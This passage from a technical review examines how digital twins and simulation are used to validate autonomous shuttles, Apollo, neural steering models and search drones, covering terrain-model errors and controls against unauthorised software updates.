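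SUMO had recorded only 28 successes among these 87 scenarios, so Autoware completed at least eight that had failed there. SUMO was therefore an imperfect predictor of which scenarios Autoware would fail. Malayjerdi also relied on the SUMO results to leave out the 33 scenarios beyond 20 metres, because most failures had occurred at shorter distances and because starting to pass from so far away was impractical for the shuttle. However, there were fewer failures beyond 20 metres because there were fewer scenarios. The failure rate in SUMO was higher at that distance, at 61% (20 of 33), compared with 46% between 10 and 20 metres.

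The verdict on the 50 runs in which the shuttle stayed behind the car depends on how the requirement is worded. These runs pass if the shuttle must avoid a collision, but fail if it must complete the route. The shuttle also came as close as 0.36 metres to the parked car, so a run without a collision can still violate the half-metre limit.

Malayjerdi also simulated an attack in which someone at the roadside shines a laser at the overtaking shuttle's lidar to create false points. Autoware mistook the points for an object on the left and ruled out the tracks on that side, so the shuttle moved back to the right too early, often into or very close to the vehicle it was passing. The attack sharply increased violations even in the scenario that had been the safest of 15 without it. Passing a test under normal conditions is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave when someone deliberately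 misleads its sensors.

### What the researchers compared with the real shuttle

Malayjerdi also tested the physical shuttle and compared the results with those of the fast and detailed simulators. Further physical experiments checked the simulated cyberattacks. According to roboticlab.eu, the team repeats simulated cases on a track, compares how the measurements change over time, and uses the differences to correct the twin or restrict the conditions in which the shuttle may operate.

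This is the right procedure, but its value for a particular verdict depends on how closely the twin matches the shuttle. Pikner and colleagues give no figures for this. Sell and colleagues report that data from pilot projects in the Estonian municipality of Rae and at the Port of Tallinn made the twin more accurate, but they don't say by how much. Readers of these two papers therefore cannot tell whether a shuttle that passes a parked car at 0.6 metres in simulation would reliably stay above the half-metre limit on the road.

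In 2022, TalTech began work on a second version of the shuttle, which runs a newer generation of Autoware. The 2021 results and the experiments with the older software are evidence about the first version, and the university would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the second has the same weaknesses.

### Searching for unintended behaviour in Oxfordshire

OmniCAV, an earlier project partly funded by the UK Government, planned to test a driverless van on a much larger modelled road network. Moylan (2020), in *Never feed it after midnight*, describes a twin of a 32-kilometre loop of urban and rural roads in Oxfordshire. Its purpose was to find unintended behaviour that appears only when a vehicle interacts with other road users, even though each component works as designed.

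The project drew its scenarios from accident databases, insurance claims and a systematic hazard analysis. The hazard analysis alone produced more than 3,000 scenarios for the driving system and 5,000 for the brakes. Moylan considered a simple pass or fail unsuitable for such complex situations, so the testers would instead check each run against a set of rules, one of which was that the van must not cause an avoidable accident. If a run satisfied all the rules, they would still check that the scenario had run correctly before counting it as evidence. This precaution is sensible because a van can also satisfy the rules when a software error prevents the pedestrian from appearing. Moylan describes the plan but does not report its results.

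"Avoidable" is difficult to program, however. The Apollo project chose narrower rules that a computer can check without human judgement.

### Turning two safety standards into rules for Apollo

In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0.0 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They call the combination a digital twin, although it did not represent a particular car.

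They started from two international standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, for example because a neural network does not recognise an unusual vehicle. From these standards, the researchers derived three properties to check:

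- The car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead (ISO 26262).
- The car obeys the speed limit (both standards).
- The collision rate stays below a set threshold (ISO 21448).

The first property shows how much work lies between a general requirement and a rule for a computer. "Safe distance" has to become a number that depends on the speed of both vehicles. The usual approach is to assume the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible while the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes only gently. The car behind must still be able to stop in time:

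safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ the response time. Awaad and colleagues set the maximum acceleration a to 5.4 m/s², the gentle braking b to 2.9 m/s², and the hard braking B to 9.8 m/s². The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead.

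If both vehicles travel at 30 km/h, the formula gives a safe distance of 8.7 metres for the response time used in the simulation, which is only 0.01 seconds. With a response time of half a second, the safe distance would be 22.3 metres. A car following at 12 metres would therefore pass with the first value and fail with the second, although its behaviour is the same.

The monitor's published code also appears to contain an error. Its third term uses the hard braking value of 9.8 m/s², but based on the reasoning above, it should use the maximum acceleration of 5.4 m/s². With a response time of 0.01 seconds, the larger value adds 13 centimetres to the safe distance and makes the test slightly stricter. With a response time of half a second, it would add about nine metres. Developers therefore have to check the scoring code as carefully as the simulator.

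### Connecting the monitor to the simulator

A monitor is a program that checks a recorded or live run against a precisely stated property. Awaad and colleagues used the monitor TP-DejaVu, which works in two phases. The first does the arithmetic, such as calculating the safe distance from the two speeds and comparing it with the actual gap. The second checks the result against a logical formula, which here requires the comparison to be true for every event.

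The formulas can also refer to earlier events. For example, a developer could require that the car brake hard only after detecting an obstacle. Because such a rule concerns only the present and the past, the monitor can determine at every moment whether the car has broken it. Such a monitor can also check a vehicle in operation, but here it checked only simulated runs.

Apollo, CARLA and the monitor are separate programs, so the researchers connected them through a central server that passes on messages and controls the time so that no program can run ahead of the others. This matters because delays between programs can distort a test, a problem Borg and colleagues also had to deal with when comparing two simulators.

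### What the monitors found

In all five scenarios, Apollo followed another vehicle on a road with a speed limit of 30 km/h. Since it is mature software, Awaad and colleagues did not expect it to break the rules by itself, so they inserted errors into its planning code:

| Scenario | Change to Apollo | Vehicle ahead | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Drives normally | None |
| II | Doubles the speed limit | Drives normally | Speed limit |
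| III | Ignores that it is too close | Drives normally | Safe distance |
| IV | Same as III | Brakes suddenly | Safe distance, collision rate |
| V | Same as II and III | Brakes suddenly | All three |

The monitors reported exactly the expected violations, which is good evidence that they work, at least for large errors of this kind. A monitor that has never reported a violation might be broken, and inserting known errors is a practical way to rule this out.

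A single incident can produce many reported violations because the monitor checks repeatedly. In scenario I, it checked the speed 7,255 times in 135 seconds, or about 54 times per second. At that rate, the 227 violations reported during scenario II's 120 seconds correspond to just over four seconds of speeding. Scenarios IV and V each contained only one collision, which the monitor kept reporting until the car had driven far enough without another.

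The experiment provides much less evidence about Apollo's safety. Awaad and colleagues take the clean result in scenario I as a sign of its "inherent safety and reliability", but at 30 km/h a car covers only 1.1 kilometres in 135 seconds. The unmodified software was also never tested with a vehicle that brakes suddenly. Without that run for comparison, it is unclear whether the inserted errors caused the collisions in scenarios IV and V or whether the original Apollo would have crashed too. Adding the run would have taken little extra work and made the result considerably more informative.

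### Measuring how narrowly a car passes

The safe-distance monitor returns only true or false. A car 10 centimetres outside the safe distance gets the same verdict as one 20 metres outside it, although a small simulator error could reverse only the first verdict.

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express this difference. It is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Awaad and colleagues mention earlier projects that used it with CARLA and to detect conflicts between two driver assistance functions. One simple property is "the gap to the car ahead always stays at or above 2 m". In STL, this is written as:

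G (gap ≥ 2)

The G stands for "globally" and means the condition must hold at every moment. Besides a true-or-false verdict, STL provides a number called robustness, which measures how far the run was from breaking the rule. For this property, it is the smallest value of (gap − 2) during the run. The car passed if the robustness is positive and failed if it is negative.

Suppose the twin records four gaps, and its gap may be wrong by up to 0.8 metres in either direction:

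| Moment | Gap in the twin | Gap − 2 m | Smallest possible real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 m | 4.0 m | 5.2 m |
| 2 | 4.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.2 m |
| 3 | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.7 m |
| 4 | 3.0 m | 1.0 m | 2.2 m |

The robustness is 0.5 metres, the smallest value in the third column. The car passes in the twin, but at the third moment the real gap could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.3 metres, and a gap of 1.7 metres would break the rule. The twin's result therefore does not show whether the real car would pass or fail.

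In general, if the twin's gap is never wrong by more than a certain amount, the robustness can't be wrong by more than that amount. This leads to three possible verdicts for an error of up to 0.8 metres:

- **Pass:** the robustness is at least 0.8 metres, so the real car also keeps the required gap.
- **Fail:** the robustness is below −0.8 metres, so the real car also breaks the rule.
- **Inconclusive:** the robustness is between these values, and the testers need a more accurate twin or a physical test.

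A verdict without such a margin can reverse when someone repeats the test on a real road. Testers can achieve the same effect by requiring a gap of 2.8 metres in the twin. An inaccurate twin disadvantages the developer, because a larger error requires a larger margin, which more good designs will fail to meet.

The margin has to cover the largest error at any moment of the run, which is harder to establish than the average error. A twin whose average stopping distance is within a metre of the real one could still be two metres out in a particular stop. Track measurements can show how large the errors usually are, but only within the validation envelope. The margin also depends on the interval between recorded values. If the car approaches the vehicle ahead at 5 metres per second and the twin records the gap every tenth of a second, the gap can shrink by half a metre between records.

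STL can also express rules with deadlines, such as "whenever the gap falls below 10 m, the car slows to 20 km/h or less within two seconds". The car needs to reach the lower speed only once before the deadline, so the monitor uses the largest margin in those two seconds. If the car's speed falls from 26 to 22 and then to 17 km/h, the margin is 3 km/h. Developers who combine rules have to be careful with the units, because it is not obvious how a margin of 3 km/h compares with one of 0.5 metres.

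### When nobody knows the right answer

All these rules require someone to specify in advance what the car must do. This is easy for collisions but difficult for many other decisions. For instance, a driving program may have to choose a steering angle for each camera image, and nobody has written down the correct angle for every bend, camera position and type of weather. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any method of deciding whether a program's output is correct.

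Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing two outputs instead of judging one. If a tester adds snow to an image of a road, the road still bends the same way, so the steering angle should stay nearly the same. With a tolerance of 3 degrees, a program passes if it steers 5 degrees to the left in the original image and 6 degrees to the left in the snowy one. If it steers 12 degrees in the snow, at least one of the two angles must be wrong, even if the tester does not know the correct angle.

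Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used Stable Diffusion XL, an AI image generator, to make such changes. They tested DAVE-2, the same type of neural network as one of those in the Donkey Car experiment, on images from the Udacity driving simulator. All three of their relations keep the direction and angle of the lane and require the output to stay within a tolerance:

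1. The background changes slightly.
2. Snow covers part of the road.
3. The lane becomes narrower.

The researchers tested whether violations of these relations could predict crashes, using simulated crashes from an earlier project called SelfOracle, which looks for signs that a neural network is in an unfamiliar situation. The table compares the three relations with SAE, the SelfOracle variant with the best overall score, and with DeepRoad, another earlier method. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a crash.

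| Method | Crashes predicted, out of 196 | False alarms | Normal cases | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 137 (70%) | 77 | 480 | 16% | 64% |
| Snow | 141 (72%) | 72 | 480 | 15% | 66% |
| Narrower lane | 135 (69%) | 87 | 480 | 18% | 61% |
| SAE | 108 (55%) | 183 | 2,848 | 6% | 37% |
| DeepRoad | 44 (22%) | 250 | 3,901 | 6% | 15% |

The new relations predicted clearly more crashes than the older methods. The narrower lane also tended to give earlier warnings, although it predicted slightly fewer crashes than the other two. The higher precision that Zhang and colleagues also emphasise is misleading, because their relations had fewer opportunities for false alarms. They scored their relations on 480 normal cases and the older methods on roughly 2,800 to 4,300.

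The false alarm rate does not have this problem, and the snow relation's rate is more than twice that of SAE. If that rate stayed at 15% with SAE's 2,848 normal cases, there would be about 427 false alarms, and precision would fall from 66% to 25%, below SAE's 37%. The new method therefore finds more crashes but also raises more false alarms. This may be a good trade during development, when a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, but it would be less attractive in a car that brakes at every alarm.

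The experiment used only simulator data, so it doesn't show whether the alarms would predict crashes of a real car. The image generator also needs too much computing power to run while a car is driving, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for development and certification.

Metamorphic testing has limits even with perfect images. A program that steers off the road in both the clear and the snowy image passes because it is consistent. The relation can also be wrong. Snow should not change the steering direction much, but it should make a car slow down, so a relation that required the same speed would fail a program for driving well. Someone still has to decide which aspects of behaviour should stay the same.

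### Choosing dangerous scenarios with a risk field

Testers can also use the simulator to look for situations that deserve closer attention. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, a paper from July 2026, assigns a risk value to every position around the car. The value combines nearby obstacles, distance from the centre of the lane, distance from the edge of the road, and comfort. For another vehicle at distance d, the obstacle risk is:

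exp(−d² / 2σ²) × (1 + λΔv)

Here σ determines how quickly the risk falls with distance, Δv is the relative speed, and λ determines how much that speed matters. If σ is 5 metres and both vehicles travel at the same speed, the risk is 0.61 at a distance of 5 metres and 0.14 at 10 metres. The framework also calculates an overall risk score for each scenario. It saves the scenarios with the highest scores, varies them and runs them again.

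Unlike a collision count, a risk score also provides useful information about near misses. If only one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, the other 9,999 all have a crash count of zero, but their risk scores show which of them came closest to crashing. Robustness in STL can guide a search in the same way.

Liu also used the risk field to train a driving program by reinforcement learning. The program lost reward whenever it entered a risky area, even if it did not crash. The experiment covered five situations: a vehicle cutting in, emergency braking, a pedestrian crossing, a blocked sensor and a slippery road. Liu compared the program with several other learning methods and with versions that lacked parts of the framework, and reports that the full version learned more steadily and better balanced safety, progress and smooth driving.

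The evidence for this is limited. Liu presents the results as curves without stating the collision rates in the text. The framework provides for data from real vehicles and roads, but Liu evaluated it only in simulation. Liu acknowledges that the conclusions could be overconfident if the twin underestimates sensor noise or the unpredictability of other road users, and recommends checking the results against real driving data.

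The choice of weights is another weakness. A scenario can reach the top of the list only if the risk score reflects what makes it dangerous. If a car's camera has failed and a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, a score based on distances will be low until shortly before the collision. Testers who rely on the score alone may discard such a scenario before discovering the fault, so they should also run some randomly chosen scenarios.

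### What passed scenarios leave untested

A list of passed scenarios covers only a tiny part of what can happen on a road. If ten properties of a situation can each take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. At one second per simulation, a single computer would need more than 300 years to run them all. Moylan points out that even one scenario can have unlimited variations, because distances and speeds can take any value in a range.

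Testers often reduce the number of runs by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. There are 4,500 pairs in total, and each run with ten properties covers 45 of them, so testers need at least 100 runs. The actual minimum is somewhat higher because some pairs inevitably occur more than once, but it is still far below ten billion. Covering every pair would reveal a fault that occurs whenever the road is wet and the sun is low, but it could easily miss one that also requires a pedestrian in dark clothing.

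These tests give no evidence about situations they didn't include or rules they didn't check. In the experiment with the parked car, Malayjerdi changed only the car's position along and across the road. Even if the shuttle had passed the car 120 times, the tests would not have shown how the shuttle responds when a door opens or a child runs out from behind the car. The three Apollo monitors would have reported no violation if the Apollo vehicle had driven through a red light at 25 km/h without hitting anyone, because none of the properties they checked mentioned traffic lights.

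The system can also fail occasionally in a scenario it has passed many times. By the formula for a clean driving record, 50 independent passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Developers can show these gaps by publishing the tested range of every parameter along with the number of tests passed. An assessor can then see, for example, that a shuttle has never driven past a parked car in the rain, and require either more tests or a restriction to dry weather.

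## Drones and the accuracy of simulated terrain

A drone following a hillside may crash if the hill is higher than in its terrain model, and a simulation that uses the same model will not reveal the danger. A shuttle bus does not have this problem because it stays on the road even if its twin has the wrong ground height.

In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025) tested a terrain model for small uncrewed aircraft systems (sUAS) in simulation and in the field. The team, from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, develops drones that work together on tasks such as searching for missing people.

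Such a drone needs to know the height of the ground for three purposes. First, it has to avoid hitting ridges. Second, it has to stay within the distances at which its software can recognise a person, and a terrain model that smooths over a gully will leave it too high above the bottom. Third, it has to report where the person is. The software calculates this by following the camera's line of sight until it meets the modelled ground, so an error in the ground's height shifts the reported position.

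Russell Bernal and colleagues call the terrain model a digital shadow and reserve "digital twin" for the larger system that includes the drones.

### Where ground heights come from

Most detailed elevation data in the United States come from aircraft with lidar. Laser pulses reflect off everything below, and their travel times give the distances. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The 3D Elevation Program (3DEP) and Its Role in Mapping Hazards* (2025), the US Geological Survey (USGS) then removes the points for buildings and vegetation to produce a model of the bare earth.

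The Notre Dame model takes its heights from this bare-earth data, with points 1 to 10 metres apart. A neural network uses satellite images to mark woodland, buildings and roads but doesn't add their heights, so a cell marked as woodland has the height of the soil under the trees.

Other drones use global satellite data. ArduPilot's *Terrain Following*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source autopilot, describes a stored grid of heights based on data from the Japanese ALOS mission. The ALOS data is a surface model, which includes trees and buildings. Two terrain files can give different heights for the same forest and both be correct if they define "ground height" differently.

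### How the errors arise

In 2022, USGS compared its roughly 10-metre grid with almost 25,000 reference points and put the typical vertical error for the contiguous United States at 0.82 metres. This is a root mean square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, so some errors are larger. Accuracy varies considerably with source data, relief and land cover. ArduPilot gives the accuracy of the ALOS data as about ±5 metres.

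Coarse resolution adds further errors. The Notre Dame model returns the height of the nearest stored point, which in a 10-metre grid can be up to 7.1 metres from the drone. On a slope that rises 4 metres in every 10, the height can be wrong by 2.8 metres even if every stored height is exact.

ArduPilot's default terrain grid has a spacing of 100 metres, and each value is the average of several points from a 30-metre grid. If eight of nine points lie on flat ground and the ninth is on a knoll 20 metres high, the average is 2.2 metres. A drone that tries to stay 15 metres above this average will fly into the knoll. ArduPilot recommends the 30-metre grid for most uses and advises against relying on terrain data for low flights.

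The data may also be old. USGS's *3DEP Quality Data by Collection Year* maps surveys from 2004 to 2026. USGS planned its first national survey around an eight-year cycle and wants to shorten this to five years in most of the country, according to *The 3D National Topography Model Call for Action*. A landslide or a new building can make a terrain model wrong the day after the survey. Neighbouring surveys also may not fit together. USGS's *New Product from the 3D Elevation Program* lists gaps between survey areas and errors from different coordinate systems among the problems that a new seamless model should remove.

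Terrain files can also contain mistakes. In early 2026, ArduPilot's developers found a fault in the terrain data on their server and corrected it on 24 February. From version 4.7, the autopilot reports an error before take-off if it finds the old data, but earlier versions give no warning. Most places were unaffected, but testers still need to record the version of the terrain data as carefully as the version of the software.

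### Four meanings of height

Even accurate numbers can cause a crash if two programs measure height from different surfaces. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Vertical Challenge of Low-Altitude Economy*, compare the systems in use:

| Type of height | Measured from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal | A smooth mathematical surface that approximates the Earth's shape | It does not directly give the height above the ground or the sea |
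| Above sea level | An average sea level, which countries define separately | The reference varies between regions |
| Above ground | The terrain directly below | It requires a sensor or a current terrain model |
| Barometric | A reference air pressure | It changes with the weather |

Satellite receivers calculate height above an ellipsoid, while many maps give height above sea level. The two can differ by tens of metres. Suppose the ground is 275 metres above sea level and a drone should fly 20 metres higher, at 295 metres. If sea level is 30 metres above the ellipsoid there and the autopilot interprets the target as height above the ellipsoid, it will aim for 265 metres above sea level, which is 10 metres below the ground.

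Near sea level, air pressure falls by about one hectopascal for every 8 metres of height. If the weather lowers the pressure by one hectopascal during a flight, an uncorrected barometer will show a climb of about 8 metres, and a drone using it to hold altitude will descend by that amount.

Yan and colleagues argue that all low-flying aircraft should use ellipsoidal height. A common standard would prevent mix-ups like the one above, but drones would still need terrain models because legal limits, such as China's 120 metres for small drones, usually refer to height above the ground.

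### Three dimensions of testing

Russell Bernal and colleagues organise their tests along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Progression |
|---|---|
| Scope of the test | One component, several components together, the complete system, acceptance by users |
| Fidelity | Software-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop, real world |
| Complexity | From a simple task on flat, open ground to cooperation between drones over steep or wooded terrain |

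Considering scope, terrain difficulty and fidelity separately makes gaps in testing easier to find. A simulated mission over the Rocky Mountains covers a wide scope and difficult terrain, but its fidelity is too low to replace a real flight along a mountainside. A hover over a flat field can't replace that flight either, because it tests very little of what makes terrain dangerous, despite its high fidelity.

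Nobody can test every combination, so the researchers link each step of a scenario to known sources of error. These include missing terrain features, inaccurate satellite positions, delays in the onboard computer and operators who misjudge the uncertainty. When a test fails, the list helps engineers decide where to look first.

### From the simulator to a farm in Michigan

The team applied this scheme to one task, in which a drone detects a person and calculates their coordinates. The first tests ran entirely in software. In one published example, the program took a drone position and camera direction and returned the expected coordinates to within a fraction of a millimetre. This result confirms the calculation but does not show that the modelled ground matches the real ground.

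Next, the researchers connected the real onboard computer and the camera's motorised mount to a simulated drone. The mount moved to the commanded angles and reported them correctly.

The team then took two drones of the same model to a farm in southern Michigan. One test area was almost flat, with about 1 metre of relief, and the other contained a gully at least 6 metres deep. A third site, a toboggan hill in northern Indiana, rose about 16 metres, but the team had no permission to fly there, so it tested from the ground. The Rocky Mountains and the hills of Oklahoma appeared only in simulation.

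| Task | Before the field tests | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Point the camera at given coordinates and calculate where it is pointing | The camera mount moved correctly | Average horizontal error about 1.5 m, maximum about 4.2 m; height error below 1 m |
| Locate a detected person | Successful | Errors of more than 10 m in some tests |
| Send the person's location to a second drone | Repeatedly successful | Some messages lost because of different network delays |

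The small errors in the first row are weak evidence that the terrain model is accurate. The software used the drone's estimated position twice, first to aim the camera and then to calculate where the camera was pointing. If the altitude estimate was wrong, the camera pointed at the wrong spot, but using the same estimate in the calculation largely cancelled the error and returned roughly the coordinates the researchers had entered. Russell Bernal and colleagues describe this effect themselves. Measuring the terrain model's own error would require an independent survey of the ground.

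Locating a person revealed the altitude error because the person's position in the image did not depend on the drone's altitude estimate. On the flat part of the farm, the terrain model put the ground at 274 to 275 metres above sea level. A drone standing on that ground reported 280 metres in one test, and 270 and then 272 metres in another test that day.

An error in a drone's estimated height above the ground causes an error in where it locates a person. Suppose a drone is 20 metres above flat ground and detects a person at an angle of 45 degrees below the horizon, so the person is 20 metres ahead. If the drone estimates its height as only 15 metres, it will place the person 15 metres ahead, which is 5 metres too close. At a shallower angle of 30 degrees, the same height error shifts the position by 8.7 metres.

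Horizontal errors also caused problems. During one set of tests at the gully, the satellites were unfavourably arranged, and the drone consistently flew too far to the left and once almost hit the trees. A better terrain model would not have prevented this, because the error was in the drone's estimate of its own position.

The team changed the receiving software because of the lost messages. Several other tests also failed at first, so the researchers redesigned algorithms and tested again. They found many of these faults cheaply in simulation, but the network delays and poor satellite reception appeared only at the farm.

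### How much clearance is left?

In an invented example, a drone searches a wooded hillside at a planned height of 20 metres above the ground. The real ground may be up to 8 metres higher than the terrain model shows, and the drone may fly up to 3 metres lower than it believes. In the worst case, the remaining clearance is:

20 − 8 − 3 = 9 metres

If the model contains only the bare earth and the hillside has trees 10 metres tall, the clearance becomes 9 − 10 = −1 metre. The drone can then hit the treetops even though both errors are within their limits.

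To stay 5 metres above 10-metre trees in the worst case, the operator has to allow for errors of 8 and 3 metres and plan a height of 8 + 3 + 10 + 5 = 26 metres. If both errors go the other way, the drone will be 37 metres above the ground, perhaps too far away to recognise a person. Better elevation data would therefore make the flight safer and the search more effective.

The 3-metre limit on altitude error may also be too optimistic. At the Michigan farm, the reading of 280 metres was 5 to 6 metres higher than the terrain model's value. An error of 6 metres would leave only 6 metres of clearance, even without trees. A drone can remove a constant error by setting its altitude to the model's value at take-off, but this would not correct later drift.

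An ordinary simulation would miss all of this, because the simulated drone would stay 20 metres above the simulated ground in every run, whatever the real hillside looked like. Testers can make the simulation more useful by raising the ground by 8 metres, lowering the drone by 3 metres and adding the trees.

### A good twin of the drone in a poor twin of the place

A more accurate twin of the drone would not correct errors in the simulated terrain. The twin's motors, battery and response to wind could match the real drone's perfectly while the hill in front of it had the wrong height. Testers must also validate the terrain at each new site, but they can reuse a validated model of the drone as long as conditions stay within its validation envelope.

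Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, use "digital twin" for a replica of an individual drone. They recommend four stages of testing and illustrate them with a drone that lands on a printed marker:

1. **Software-in-the-loop:** The first version of the landing software often lost sight of the marker, and glare or branches could hide it.
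2. **Hardware-in-the-loop:** Tests with the real flight controller and onboard computer revealed delays and showed that the computer needed careful cooling.
3. **Controlled flights:** The drone flew on a safety line in a warehouse and landed within about 5 centimetres of the marker's centre.
4. **Field flights:** On a university test field, the error grew to about 15 centimetres, mainly because of wind during the final descent.

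The hardware-in-the-loop tests had also shown an accuracy of about 5 centimetres, but neither those tests nor the warehouse flights included realistic gusts. The team adjusted the controller after the outdoor flights.

Jiang and colleagues warn that many commercial developers skip simulation and rely on real flights, which is expensive and can be dangerous. Their source is a 2020 study of robotics simulators, which is weak evidence of what drone companies do now.

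Their landing results also do not apply to terrain following, because the drone did not depend on a stored terrain model. It measured its height with a laser sensor and steered towards a marker it could see.

### What the farm cannot show about other sites

The Notre Dame flights used only one type of drone, in a region with hills but no mountains. The researchers had not yet evaluated flight over hilly terrain at a constant height, which is the task in the clearance example. They also had not carried out acceptance tests with users. Their results show that the test method can find faults, but do not give an error limit that an operator could use on another hillside.

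Russell Bernal and colleagues mention a digital twin of an Andean mountain region by Valencia and colleagues, in which simulated flights closely matched real ones even in gusts. This match is good evidence that the twin predicts how the drone moves, but it does not by itself show that the simulated terrain is accurate, because a drone can follow the predicted path exactly and still pass closer to the ground than the model shows.

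An operator can check a new site by comparing the terrain model with surveyed heights at randomly chosen points. If all 59 points are within tolerance, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the model is within tolerance over at least 95% of the area. On a 10-hectare site, the remaining 5% could still cover 5,000 square metres, enough for a ridge or a group of trees. The operator also needs to look for high points along the planned route, for example with a laser sensor on a first flight at a safe height.

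## Software updates and the prevention of unauthorised changes

Terrain data usually goes out of date over months or years, but a manufacturer can replace a whole fleet's driving software overnight. After such an update, the old test results describe software that the fleet no longer runs.

If a shuttle bus passes 3,000 simulated runs, the result applies only to the configuration tested: the program code, neural network weights (the numbers learned in training), settings, maps and hardware. Retraining the pedestrian detector may change when the shuttle brakes, even if the code stays the same. Two shuttles with identical software can also behave differently if one has a newer camera.

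Some of the old evidence may still be valid after an update. A new passenger display should not affect braking if it runs on its own computer. But if it shares a processor with the pedestrian detector, it may slow the detector down. At 20 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 1.1 metres to the stopping distance, which is more than the one-metre gap the shuttle has to leave in front of a pedestrian. Developers therefore have to explain, for each old result they want to keep, why the change does not affect it.

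### Inappropriate and unauthorised changes

Objective ARC3-1 in the Safety Critical Systems Club's guide is "Inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations do not occur." An adaptation is a change to the system's behaviour after its release.

An adaptation is inappropriate if it does not achieve its aim. For example, an update might make the system worse in common or rare situations, disturb another component, or arrive in the wrong data format. An adaptation is unauthorised if nobody with the necessary authority has approved it. According to the guide, unauthorised changes can come from a malicious outsider, a rogue employee, or developers who release an update before it has completed the required checks.

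A change can be unauthorised without being harmful. If an engineer corrects a braking fault and sends the correction straight to the fleet, it may work perfectly, but nobody has evidence that it does. A manufacturer can also follow every approval procedure and still release an update that makes its vehicles more dangerous.

The Safety Critical Systems Club names cyber security and management as two defences against unauthorised changes. Cyber security mainly keeps outsiders away from the software, but it does little to prevent a hurried release, because the people responsible have legitimate access. Management has to prevent hurried releases with rules about who may release an update and what they must check first. Guarding against a rogue employee requires both defences, for example restricted access to the release system and a rule that a second person must approve every release.

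Testing is the main defence against inappropriate changes. The club suggests that developers set a minimum level of performance for each of a collection of situations, and reject any update that falls short in one of them. An update that helped a shuttle detect pedestrians in daylight but took it below the minimum at dusk would be rejected, even if the shuttle's average performance had improved. Developers also need to revise the collection when the system or its surroundings change.

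People who work with the system may also need new training. The club advises developers to consider the combined effect of all updates since the last training. Five small updates might each seem too minor to mention to the shuttle's remote operators, but together they could make the operators' expectations wrong.

### Before, during and after an installation

Objective ARC3-2 requires the system to behave appropriately before, during and after an adaptation. This is difficult because a vehicle may be driving when the update arrives, and because the installation takes time and may fail. A safe installation could proceed as follows:

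1. **Check the starting version.** The developers need a known baseline. If an update replaces only some files and the shuttle is not running the version they expected, the result is a combination that nobody has tested.
2. **Wait for a safe moment.** The Safety Critical Systems Club gives the example of a car that is stationary and empty, with the parking brake on and the engine off. Another option is to allow updates only in certain places, such as the owner's garage.
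3. **Install the update.** The vehicle must stay where it is until the installation is complete. If it has two copies of the driving system, one can keep working while the other changes, and the vehicle can switch over at a suitable time.
4. **Check the result.** Data checks and built-in tests should detect an incomplete installation.
5. **Return to the last good version if the installation has failed.** This is possible only if the vehicle has kept a copy of it.

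The manufacturer also has to plan for vehicles that can rarely install an update safely. A delivery van that runs almost around the clock could otherwise keep a dangerous fault for weeks after a fix is available.

Going back to the old version is a poor solution if the update was meant to correct a serious fault. In that case, the club wants the vehicle to be able to stay in its safe state instead. Sometimes restricting use is enough. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) describes a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While still working on a correction, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps.

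### Seven controls between a change and the road

Manufacturers can combine several controls, each of which has gaps that another may cover:

| Control | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change request that describes the change and the parts it affects | Changes that nobody has thought through | Side effects that the author did not foresee |
| Regression tests in the twin, which repeat earlier tests with the new version | New faults in the tested situations | Rare faults, untested situations and errors in the twin |
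| Independent release approval | Releases that skipped their checks, or an employee acting alone | Faults that the test evidence does not reveal |
| Signed software | Software from anyone without the signing key | Faulty software that the manufacturer has signed, or a stolen key |
| Integrity check on the vehicle | Damaged or altered files | Changes outside the checked files, such as a camera knocked out of position |
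| Record of the installed version | Uncertainty about which vehicles have a fault | Vehicles whose records are wrong |
| Monitoring in operation | Continued use of a version that misbehaves | The first failures, and failures that nobody notices |

Signing uses a pair of digital keys. The release system calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every character in the file, then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The vehicle holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If an attacker changes the required distance to pedestrians in the file from 1 metre to 0.5 metres, the hash changes, the signature no longer matches, and the vehicle rejects the file.

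A valid signature shows who released the software, but not whether it is free of faults. An attacker could send the vehicle an old version that has a genuine signature and a known weakness. Vehicles can prevent this by refusing older versions, but then they could not return to the last working version after a failed update. The manufacturer therefore has to permit certain older versions explicitly.

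The vehicle should repeat the integrity check whenever it starts, because someone with physical access could alter the software after installation. The program that performs the check needs protection too, for example by storing it in read-only memory. Otherwise an attacker could replace it with one that always reports success.

The controls also have to apply to the same file. If engineers rebuild the software after the regression tests, perhaps with a newer version of a tool, the person who approves the release may approve a file that nobody has tested. Comparing the hashes of the tested and released files is a simple way to prevent this.

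### Legal duties under UN Regulations 155 and 156

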